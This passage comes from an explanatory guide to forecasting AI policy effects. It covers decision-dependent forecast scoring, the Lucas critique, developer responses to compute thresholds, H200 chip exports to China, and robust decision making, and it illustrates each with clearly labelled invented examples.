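A question about what would happen "under" a measure can be read in two ways. It can mean what to expect on learning that the measure was adopted, or what adopting it would cause. Suppose a survey asks when AI will outperform people at every task under a US–Chinese agreement to slow development. One expert might give an early date, reasoning that the two rivals would sign only if AI were already advancing alarmingly fast, even while believing that the agreement would cause a delay. Another expert might read the question causally and give a late date. The average of the two answers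 would have no clear meaning.

The wording of a question may also affect forecasts more than the measure itself does. Sarma and colleagues report a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a single definition, changing how the question is framed can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years. If a survey asks about timelines with and without a licensing law but frames the two questions differently, a five-year difference between the answers is not evidence that the law would cause a delay.

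### When a false forecast earns a better score

So far the forecasters have been honest. Suppose a government is choosing between an inspection programme with a 0.5 chance of halving AI misuse and a reporting rule with a 0.1 chance (the numbers are again invented). It asks a forecaster for both probabilities, adopts the measure with the higher forecast, and scores the forecast for that measure by squared error, where lower is better.

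For an honest forecast $p$, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. If the forecaster honestly gives the inspection programme 0.5, the government adopts it and the expected error is 0.25. If the forecaster gives the programme only 0.05, the government adopts the reporting rule instead. The forecast of 0.1 for that rule is accurate, so the expected error falls to 0.09. Nobody tests the false 0.05, because the government never runs the programme. The false forecast therefore improves the forecaster's expected score, while reducing the chance of halving misuse from 50% to 10%.

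Othman and Sandholm first formalized this problem in 2010. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes it as a new way for predictions to influence events, created by the conditional questions meant to remove the old one. Although conditioning can guarantee that a correct forecast exists, as the previous section explained, it does not give the forecaster a reason to report it.

Rewarding forecasters for improving on earlier forecasts can also give them a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market. The market's forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's true chance is 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly,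 the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not change the wind forecast. If the expert reports solar honestly but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

The example depends on this expert trading last, because a later trader could profit by correcting the lie about wind. A single official adviser also has no such rival. A public ranking of forecasters by accuracy creates the same temptation to lie, even when no money is involved. Many people would rather be honest than climb a ranking, but a system that relies on their honesty doesn't need to score them.

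### What honest forecasts cost

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, remove the incentive to lie by having the decision maker choose partly at random. Every option gets some chance, and the decision maker divides the score by the chance that the chosen option had. If option $a$ has probability $d_a$ and its forecast has an expected error of $L_a$, the expected total is

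$$\sum_a d_a \cdot \frac{L_a}{d_a} = \sum_a L_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. In the example, an honest forecast gives a total of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Forecasting 0.05 for the inspection programme raises the total to about 0.54, because the government might now run the programme and discover the error.

With the lottery, the government will sometimes choose the worse option. If it gives the reporting rule a 10% chance, the overall chance of success falls from 50% to 46%, still far better than the 10% that the lie produced. Changing the scoring rule can't remove the need for a lottery, because Chen and colleagues proved that strict incentives for honesty in such a market are possible if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The reason is much the same as in Dynomight's theorem, because two beliefs that differ only about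 an option nobody will choose must receive the same score.

The smaller an option's chance of being chosen, the more the organiser might have to pay. Scores for an option with a 1% chance must be multiplied by 100, which raises the largest possible payment by the same factor. If the largest payment before weighting were £10,000 and the budget £200,000 (both invented), each option would need a chance of at least 5%.

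Chen and colleagues also admit that a promise to choose at random is hard to believe. A manager who has learned which of two developers is faster will want to hire that one. A parliament would find it even harder to adopt a safety law chosen by lottery if it expected the law to fail. A safety agency could more plausibly use a lottery to choose which companies to inspect first, especially if it cannot inspect them all this year.

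A government that only wants to know what to do can ask one expert for a recommendation instead. The 2014 paper shows that the government can then pay the expert so that recommending the government's preferred option is best for the expert, without any lottery. This works for a broad class of preferences, including wanting the best average result. But the government gets no probabilities for other people to check or use.

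Boeken and colleagues offer a related method that does produce a forecast. They first prove that no ordinary accuracy score works for every way in which forecasts might influence a decision. They then assume that the decision maker always takes the option that looks best given the forecast, and they pay the forecaster according to how good the result is. Under this scheme, steering the government towards the reporting rule reduces the forecaster's pay. But a forecast of 0.9 for the inspection programme would earn as much as the true 0.5, because the government would choose the programme either way.

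They therefore add a small bonus for accuracy. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the bonus is 0.3 times one minus the squared error, an honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.725. A forecaster who steers the government to the reporting rule expects 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.373. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap between the options, here 0.4, and the government has to know a lower limit for that gap before it asks for the forecasts. If two measures may be almost equally good, hardly any bonus is safe. The government also has to measure the result's value, which is difficult when the benefits include disasters that did not happen. Even then, the forecasts for the measures it does not choose may be inaccurate.

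Their other remedy is to penalise only the error that the forecaster could have avoided, which is $(p-f)^2$ for a true probability $p$ and a forecast $f$. Leaving out the uncertainty that even a perfect forecast would face takes away the forecaster's reason to prefer the easier reporting rule. Nobody knows $p$, but an evaluator can estimate the avoidable error if $n$ comparable places adopt the same measure and it succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of them, using

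$$(\hat p-f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

Suppose the forecast probability of success was 0.5, and the inspection programme succeeds in 12 of the 20 cities that run it. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/19, or about −0.003. A negative estimate means that the gap between the observed success rate of 0.6 and the forecast of 0.5 is no larger than chance would explain.

The method needs at least two results for each adopted measure, so it suits city programmes but not a national law passed once. It also gives the forecaster no incentive to be honest about measures that nobody adopts. In the two-measure example, the honest forecaster and the one who lies about the inspection programme both have an avoidable error of zero.

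According to Boeken and colleagues, Hudson's solution is to make several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. This could remove the reason to steer the government. If two forecasters both know that the reporting rule has a 0.1 chance, steering the government towards it lowers both their errors to 0.09, so neither gains on the other. But a rival who knows much less about the subject offers weaker protection.

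None of these methods is easy to apply to a single national AI law. It is usually more practical to ask several experts who have no stake in the choice, pay them a fixed fee and publish their reasons. The 2014 paper points out that a fixed fee gives experts no real incentive to be accurate, but also no reason to lie.

### Wording the question

"What will the risk be if parliament passes the identity-check law?" leaves the expert to guess why parliament passed it. A causal version would be:

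> Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a public lottery decides whether the identity-check law takes effect for the rest of the year. No news about AI influences the draw. What is the probability that the national register records a serious AI incident between 1 March and 31 December if the law takes effect? What is it if the law does not take effect?

The lottery is imaginary, but it stops the expert from treating the law as a sign of danger. For questions of this kind:

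- Give a cause of adoption that has nothing to do with the outcome. If a lottery seems too strange, use a court ruling on a procedural point.
- Set the date of adoption close to the date of the question, so that little can happen in between to influence both the law and the risk.
- Ask about adoption and non-adoption in the same words, with the same outcome and period, and put both questions to the same experts.
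- Let the consequences of the measure follow. Telling experts to assume that companies behave as before would remove part of its effect, and adding "and companies comply fully" would assume part of the answer.
- If the experts think that the effect depends on the state of the world, ask for each state separately. In the invented country, one expert who expects a dangerous world and another who expects a calm one could then discover that they agree about the measure.
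- Ask separately what the experts would expect if they simply learned from the news that parliament had passed the law. In the invented country that answer would be 0.33, against 0.225 for the lottery, and the gap would tell the minister how much the experts read into the decision itself.
- Tell the experts how the government will use and score their answers. If the answers may determine which law it passes, do not reward accuracy on that law alone.

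## Working out how people respond to a measure

An expert who estimates the effect of an identity-check law has to judge what companies and users will do once it is in force. Their past behaviour may be a poor guide, because they were acting under the old rules and a new rule can change how they act.

### The Lucas critique

The best-known example is the Phillips curve. After the Second World War, economists noticed that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. Many believed that a government could therefore stimulate demand to reduce unemployment and accept some inflation, or reduce inflation and accept more unemployment, as the Mercatus Center's *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas* explains. In the 1970s, however, the United States and several other countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

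Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment $u$ depends on how far inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation that people expected, $\pi^e$, when they agreed their wages:

$$u = 6 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e).$$

For twenty years inflation has stayed between 1% and 3%, so everyone expects 2%. In the data, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that relies on those data will conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment from 6% to 4%. In the first year it does, because wages lag behind prices, so companies hire more people. Once workers expect 6% inflation and ask for higher wages, unemployment goes back to 6% and inflation stays at 6%.

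Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned this into a general criticism. The economic models of the time had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes policy, $\varepsilon$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists changed $x$ and kept $\theta$ the same. But $\theta$ summarises decisions that people made while expecting a certain kind of policy, so a different policy will change it. Lucas concluded that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what alternative policies would actually do.

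Lucas accepted that econometric models could forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and shifting them by the average of their recent errors, which worked well for the next few quarters because people usually adapt slowly. Someone who refits the trend in AI time horizons every few months may also forecast the next few months well, yet have no idea how a licensing law would change the trend.

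Francesco Sergi recounts that Keynesian economists in the 1970s and 1980s dismissed the critique as a general principle of little practical relevance. They argued that the parameters of their models had stayed stable and that supply shocks explained the troubles of the 1970s more simply. How far the parameters move is a question for evidence, and they may hardly move when a change is small and familiar. If inflation in the invented country rises to 3% for a year, people have seen that before and will probably go on expecting 2%, so the old relation still gives a good estimate. If it stays at 3% for ten years, they will notice and probably change what they expect, which would make the old relation less reliable.

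A central bank that has raised interest rates by a quarter of a point dozens of times can learn a lot from its records about how people respond. A legislature passing its first licensing law for AI models has no such records, because no developer has ever had to respond to such a law.

### Letting each actor respond in turn

Without such records, the analyst has to work out the responses from what people want and what they can do:

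1. List everyone whose choices affect the outcome, including those whom the measure does not bind, such as foreign governments.
2. Write down each actor's aim and options, with the cost of each option and the time it takes.
3. Add the measure to the present situation and let one actor choose its best option, given what the others are doing.
4. Let the next actor respond to the new situation, and keep going round.
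5. Stop when no actor would gain by changing course alone.

Game theorists call that end point a Nash equilibrium. If $u_i$ is what actor $i$ gets, $a_i$ is its choice and $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's choices, then for every actor and every alternative $a_i$,

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*).$$

It resembles a self-consistent forecast, except that here people react to the measure and to one another, whether or not anybody publishes a projection.

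In step 2, analysts easily forget how long each response takes. A user can switch to another provider in an afternoon, but a government needs years to build its own chip industry. A projection for next year should include the first response and leave out most of the second.

### A threshold on training compute

Suppose a new law requires an outside safety test for any model whose training uses at least $10^{26}$ operations. Developers plan 20 such training runs next year, and 8 of them would use no more than twice the threshold (all numbers in this example are invented). If the developers redesign those 8 to fall below the threshold, the law covers 12 runs, a drop of 40%.

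Why those 8? Let $C$ be the cost of the test to the developer, including the delay, and let $V$ be the value a model loses each time the developer halves its training compute. A run at $r$ times the threshold needs $\log_2 r$ halvings to get below it. The developer gains by redesigning if $V \log_2 r < C$, which means

$$r < 2^{C/V}.$$

If $C$ and $V$ are both £20 million, the limit is a factor of two. If the agency makes the test quicker and halves its cost, the limit falls to about 1.4. With the 8 runs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only 4 developers would then redesign, and the law would cover 16 runs.

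The agency could respond by lowering the threshold to $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. All 20 original runs would then be at least twice the threshold, so their developers would do best to keep the original designs and take the test. Developers of runs between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations would shrink them instead.

| Invented case | Original 20 runs tested | Smaller runs redesigned |
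|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶, nobody responds | 20 | None |
| Threshold of 10²⁶, developers respond | 12 | None |
| The same, with the test at half the cost | 16 | None |
| Threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, developers respond | 20 | All those just above the new threshold |

If the agency wanted to test only the 20 large runs, the responses have settled, because nobody gains by acting differently. If it also wants to test the smaller runs, it will lower the threshold again and the next group of developers will redesign their runs.

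Less coverage does not always mean more danger. A developer who cuts a run from $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ operations to just under $10^{26}$ will normally end up with a weaker model, so the law has had some effect even though the model isn't tested. But if the developer makes up the difference with better data or methods, an equally capable model goes untested. The analyst should therefore count runs and also project how much dangerous capability escapes testing.

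According to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, designers such as Nvidia sold products engineered to fall just below the performance limits. A year later, the government tightened the rules to cover those products.

A compute threshold also weakens when nobody is trying to avoid it. Training methods improve, so the same capability needs less compute each year. If the requirement starts at $C_0$ and efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ a year, then after $t$ years it is

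$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

If a capability needed $10^{26}$ operations, it would need about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ a year later if efficiency tripled, and about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ if it grew sixfold. The requirement would halve in less than eight months at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. A developer planning a run at twice the threshold could therefore wait a few months and train an equally capable model below it, without deliberately working around the law. To keep testing that capability, the agency would have to divide its threshold by three or six every year, and the law would soon cover small companies and university laboratories.

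This drift happens with or without the law, so it belongs in both projections. If the law gives developers an extra reason to look for efficient methods, only the additional efficiency gain counts as a response to the law.

### When the responses do not settle

Sometimes the actors keep responding to one another and never settle. Suppose an agency can watch only one of two routes by which people get access to a model for misuse. Watching the first route stops 80% of attempts on it, watching the second stops 60% of attempts on it, and the agency stops none on the route it isn't watching (these numbers are also invented). If the agency always watches the first route, misusers switch to the second. If the agency then watches the second, they switch back to the first.

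The agency can end the chase by choosing at random each day. If it watches the first route with probability $p$, misusers are indifferent between the routes when

$$0.8p = 0.6(1-p),$$

so $p$ is about 0.43, and the agency stops about 34% of attempts whichever route they take. An analyst who assumed that misusers would stay on the first route would have projected 80%. If the agency cannot act at random, perhaps because inspectors need months to move, the analyst should report the range of results over the cycle and say who is likely to have moved last on the date of the projection.

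Other situations have several end points. Suppose two companies each choose strict or light checks on their users. Customers trust the whole industry more if both are strict, but if only one is strict, it loses business to the other.

| Invented yearly profits, £ million | B strict | B light |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 9 |
| A light | A 9, B 4 | A 7, B 7 |

If both companies run strict checks, neither gains by relaxing them, and if both run light checks, neither gains by tightening alone. The analyst should publish a separate projection for each end point, since an average would describe a market that never exists, and should say which one is nearer to where the companies are now. A measure's main effect may be to move people from one end point to the other. For example, if both companies start with light checks, a law that requires strict ones for a single year could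 lead them to keep strict checks after it lapses. A projection that assumed they would return to light checks would miss most of the law's benefit.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 came from Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, but companies still used Hopper chips to train leading AI models.

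Just before the announcement, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) had projected how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips produced in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much, depending on Chinese demand and on whether American companies used a faster number format that only the newest chips support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected that three million exported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that sales in the millions could upend the AI race, while a "slow drip" would matter far less.

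The volume in these projections depended on what the US government allowed and what Chinese companies wanted. Demand looked strong. Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. In January the US government began to review export applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including American testing of the chips and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to US customers.

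Yet in July 2026 reports still described the sales as "minimal". *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came only in August. The missing actor was Beijing, whose reluctance to rely more on American technology caused the delay, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, another Reuters report. It also cites a July report that Chinese officials might admit fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running them.

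If $D$ is what Chinese companies want to buy, $L$ what Washington licenses and $I$ what Beijing lets in, the number that reaches mainland China legally is at most

$$Q = \min(D, L, I).$$

| Limit | Reported quantity |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders | More than 2 million H200s |
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Beijing's possible import approvals | Fewer than 200,000 H200s |

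The three figures cover slightly different chips and periods, but their order is clear enough. Washington could have doubled its approvals without any more chips reaching mainland China. Prices also suggest that weak demand did not cause the shortfall. One person told Reuters that by late October sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price the year before.

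There were signs that Beijing might reject the H200. The Institute for Progress recorded that Chinese regulators had recently banned two weaker Nvidia chips to promote domestic ones, but it expected the H200 to be different because China made nothing comparable and had not restricted it. An early comment published by the Council on Foreign Relations raised the possibility that Beijing would reject the H200 as it had rejected one of the weaker chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes an open debate in China at the time over whether to buy the best foreign chips or pursue self-reliance. An analyst who had listed "Beijing" and "Chinese technology companies" as separate actors would at least have needed to ask which of them decides.

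The institute assumed unrestricted exports, and Washington kept restrictions, so the low sales do not refute its figures. But they show the danger of reading "6.7 to 1.2 times" as the effect of Trump's decision.

Nvidia's sales to China later grew, then stopped. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She did not explain why. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. Two unnamed people claimed that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with the sales figure because those chips would cost about $16 billion.

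Chinese companies also had other ways to get computing power, so imports of one chip understate what they gained. James reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Companies rented advanced chips in data centres in South-East Asia until Washington restricted that in November, and three of them ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, said in September that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. The timing alone doesn't show how much US policy contributed to the earlier date.

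Some buyers responded before the rules were final. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments on the draft conditions and passed their position to US agencies. It is unclear whether the agencies changed anything as a result. Even so, an analyst who treats the text of a measure as fixed may miss responses made while it is being drafted.

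### Stories, exercises and models

Writing the future out as a story can help an analyst find actors or options that are easy to overlook. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal describe a plausible course of events in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody could do better by acting differently. An international agreement often fails this test, because countries that were racing before they signed will look for ways out.

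The group found such a gap in its own work. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI systems outperformed the best programmers, then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology that did not exist. It went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop that technology.

A story follows one path, so it is awkward to write that a government nationalises the AI companies "with 38% probability". Vivid detail can also make the path seem more likely than it is. The group admits both problems and treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. One team also invents everyone's behaviour, so anything it overlooks in step one will be missing throughout.

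Exercises involve more people. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, participants advise the US president during an imagined AI crisis, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI itself and asks for government support.

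The recommendations depended on what participants believed about the technology. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. So an analyst can't identify a single best response for the US government without first specifying what its officials believe.

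For a second *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, using a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and over whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only increased it. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

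Participants in these exercises advise the American side, while the scenario's designers decide the crisis and China's programme. The exercises are good evidence of how US officials might reason, but weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond. The AI Futures Project says its tabletop exercise gets closer to an equilibrium because each participant follows the goals of an assigned role. But an American expert playing a Chinese planner may still choose what an American would.

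Formal models are better at showing how large a response might be. The rule $r < 2^{C/V}$ is a very small formal model, and anyone who doubts its result can see that it depends on the ratio of the test's cost to the value of compute. An agent-based model goes further by simulating many actors who follow their own rules and influence one another.

Suppose 100 companies are deciding whether to redesign their training runs (invented numbers). The first will do it regardless, the second once one other company has, the third once two others have, and so on, so all 100 end up redesigning. If the second company instead waits for two others, only the first redesigns. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots. A survey of the companies' average attitude would give almost the same result in both cases, so the analyst should run such a model many times with slightly different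 rules, and shouldn't trust any single figure if the results vary this much.

Stories and exercises are good at identifying actors and options, so it makes sense to start with them and then use a model to check whether those actors and options matter. Someone assigned to play the Chinese government in December 2025 might well have proposed an import limit. The formula for $Q$ would then have shown that the limit could outweigh anything the US government decided.

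### Governments that do not follow their interests

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that the equilibrium test fails for leaders like Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to come from ego or whim. The commenter would treat a country as a rational actor only if it had long behaved like one.

The history of the H200 gives this objection a good deal of support. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links Trump's approval to his strong personal relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned in November 2026 over a scandal in his private life that raised national security questions, and within days Washington tightened its controls. The board reinstated him on 23 November. A list of American interests drawn up a year earlier would not have included any of this. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As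 China Seeks To Contain Chip War* attributes the new restrictions, which came while Trump was still calling Xi his friend, to divisions within the administration.

The Chinese government was easier to predict. It had said it wanted to depend less on American technology, and it had already turned away weaker Nvidia chips. It then limited imports of the H200, even though Chinese companies wanted the chip. The mistake was to confuse the companies' interests with the government's.

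The AI Futures Project answers that actors may fail to pursue their interests, for example through ignorance or poor coordination, but that a scenario should then explain why. That is fair to ask of someone writing a story, but it does not help much when a government acts on whim. An analyst can do better by dividing a government into the people and bodies that decide, such as a president, a trade department and a legislature, and giving each its own aims. When past conduct and a theory of the national interest disagree, past conduct should count for more. If a government has an erratic record, the analyst should project more than one response. For example, "Washington keeps the licences" and "Washington withdraws them within a year" are both plausible enough to need their own projections.

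## Testing measures on developers, models and users across scenarios

A measure that works if Washington keeps its chip licences may fail if it withdraws them. An analyst who can't say which is more likely can still look for a measure that works acceptably in both cases, and work out what would make it fail.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, who had argued against consensus probabilities in climate policy, and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for testing measures across scenarios, called robust decision making. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

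Most decision analysts first ask people to agree on how likely each future is, then calculate which policy is best. Lempert and his colleagues start with the policies and ask in which futures each one would fail. Two officials who will never agree on the odds of rapid AI progress may still agree that a particular law would be useless if it happened. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Decision makers state their aims, the measures open to them and the uncertainties that matter. Analysts supply a model that links them.
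2. The analysts run the model for every measure in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. They look for the conditions under which each measure misses its aims.
4. The decision makers compare the measures and see what they would give up by choosing one over another.
5. Everyone tries to repair the measures, often by adding a step to take later if things go badly, and the analysts run the futures again.

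In an early application, Lempert and David Robalino compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search program picked out 1,611 very different combinations of them that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Projected emissions for the middle of this century still differed by up to a factor of ten, so matching the historical record had done little to narrow the range of projections. Using taxes and subsidies together proved robust.

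### Losses and regret in three scenarios

Three scenarios are enough to show the arithmetic, though a real study would need far more. The numbers below are invented. Each is a loss from 0 to 100 that combines the harm from AI with the cost of the measure.

| Invented losses | Slow progress, open models a year behind | Current pace, open models four months behind | Fast progress, powerful models used inside laboratories before release |
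|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Developer audits | 28 | 45 | 55 |
| Model tests before release | 18 | 40 | 80 |
| User checks | 15 | 50 | 88 |

User checks halve the loss when progress is slow, because anyone who fails the check is left with an open model that is a year out of date. When open models are only four months behind, the same person can wait. In the fast scenario, the main danger comes from unreleased models, so checking users hardly helps and a test before release comes too late. Auditors can look inside the laboratory, but they do little about misuse by users, which causes most of the harm in the slow scenario.

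Regret is how much worse a measure does in a scenario than the best available measure would have done there. If $L(a,s)$ is the loss from measure $a$ in scenario $s$, then

$$R(a,s) = L(a,s) - \min_b L(b,s).$$

User checks are the best measure in the slow scenario, with a loss of 15, so audits have a regret of 28 − 15 = 13. The last column below uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the slow, current and fast scenarios.

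| Invented example | Regret, slow | Regret, current | Regret, fast | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 15 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 51.0 |
| Developer audits | 13 | 5 | 0 | 13 | 38.5 |
| Model tests before release | 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 37.0 |
| User checks | 0 | 10 | 33 | 33 | 40.1 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here means audits. An official who trusts the scenario weights would choose model tests instead, because their expected loss is 1.5 points lower.

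The officials may not need to settle on exact weights. If the current-pace scenario keeps its weight of 0.3, audits have the lower expected loss whenever the fast scenario has a probability above about 24%. Two officials who put the fast scenario at 30% and 60% should therefore choose the same measure, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. User checks have the lowest expected loss only if the slow scenario has a probability of at least 73%.

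When measures are compared by maximum regret, adding a bad option can change the choice between good ones. Suppose someone proposes a ban on publishing model weights, with losses of 2, 70 and 95. Nobody would choose it, because it does worse than taking no measure in two of the three scenarios. But it is now the best option in the slow scenario, so the largest regret of audits rises to 26, while that of model tests stays at 25. Savage's rule would then favour model tests. It is therefore often safer to set a limit on losses and check which measures stay within it in every scenario. If the limit is 60, audits are the only robust measure in the original table, and if it is 50, no measure is robust.

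### Finding the conditions of failure

Analysts can see where a measure fails across three scenarios by looking at each one, but for a thousand they use scenario discovery, in which an algorithm looks for a simple description of the failures. The analyst first marks as a failure every run in which the loss is above the limit. The algorithm starts with all the runs and cuts off a thin slice at one end of one input's range, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this until it has a small box of input ranges, such as "open models less than five months behind, and capability doubling in less than six months".

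According to *REDS* (2019), a paper on finding such boxes with fewer model runs, a good box covers much of the region of interest, includes little else and leaves out inputs with little effect. A box's coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density is the share of runs inside it that are failures.

Suppose user checks fail in 200 of 1,000 runs (these numbers are invented too). The box above contains 180 runs, of which 150 are failures, so its coverage is 75% and its density is 83%. Adding a third condition might shrink the box to 126 runs with 120 failures, which would raise density to 95% but lower coverage to 60%. An agency that wants early warning would probably keep the wider box, while one that has to justify an expensive intervention might prefer the narrower one.

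The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* gives a less clear-cut example, with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. All 45 runs in the first box are of interest, so its density is perfect, but the box misses the other 44. Describing it also takes limits on six inputs, which most ministers would struggle to remember.

The analyst chose which futures to run and may have included many extreme ones on purpose, so the share of runs in which a measure fails is not the probability that it will fail. If a measure fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, the analyst learns only that it can fail and what the failing runs have in common.

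Knowing why a measure fails makes it easier to repair. Audits do badly in the slow scenario because auditors ignore customers, so audits could also cover how each company screens its customers. Model tests do badly in the fast scenario because they come just before release. The law could require them earlier, before a developer uses a model in its own research.

| Invented losses after repair | Slow | Current | Fast | Largest regret |
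|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits that include customer screening | 19 | 43 | 56 | 4 |
| Model tests before internal use | 20 | 42 | 60 | 5 |

Of the two repairs, the extended audits do one point worse in the fast scenario, and the earlier tests do two points worse in the slow and current ones. Both rely on developers to tell the agency that a new model exists, so the next round of runs should include futures in which a developer hides one.

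### When a measure changes the odds

So far the scenarios have had the same weights whichever measure the government adopts, but audits might change those weights. If auditors can see how a laboratory uses its unreleased models, its managers may use the models more cautiously, which would make the fast scenario less likely.

Suppose audits move 0.1 of weight from the fast scenario to the slow one. Their expected loss becomes 0.6 × 28 + 0.3 × 45 + 0.1 × 55 = 35.8. Model tests, which don't change the weights, still have an expected loss of 37.0, so the order reverses. A shift of just under 0.06 would make the two equal.

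An analyst who applies one set of weights to every row cannot find this, because the weights should depend on the measure:

$$E[L \mid do(a)] = \sum_s P(s \mid do(a))\,L(a,s).$$

The regret table doesn't help either, because it compares measures within one scenario, as if the same future would have arrived whatever the government chose. Audits have zero regret in the fast scenario because no other measure does better there, yet their loss is still 55. Avoiding that scenario altogether would greatly reduce the loss, but the table doesn't include that benefit.

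If audits drove a leading developer to a country that supervised it less, they might also make the fast scenario more likely, which would weaken the case for audits. The analyst should therefore try several shifts in the scenarios' probabilities, in both directions. A more thorough solution is to build the scenarios only from things the measure can't influence, such as how hard the remaining technical problems are, and to use the model to calculate how much laboratories rely on unreleased systems. This is difficult for a large measure, because a strict enough law could influence almost anything.

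### Where the scores come from

Analysts can use an economic model to calculate losses for carbon taxes. No comparable model exists for most AI policies, so anyone testing those policies has to get scores from another source.

For *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, drew up a list of more than forty policy options and asked which would help Europe in all of five futures. Progress slows in "Plateau", a few companies dominate in "Big AI", the United States and China compete in "Arms Race", and AI systems automate their own improvement in "Takeoff". In "Diplomacy", governments start to coordinate after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. Seven CFG staff members separately rated each option for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, judged how it would do in each future, and picked their ten favourites.

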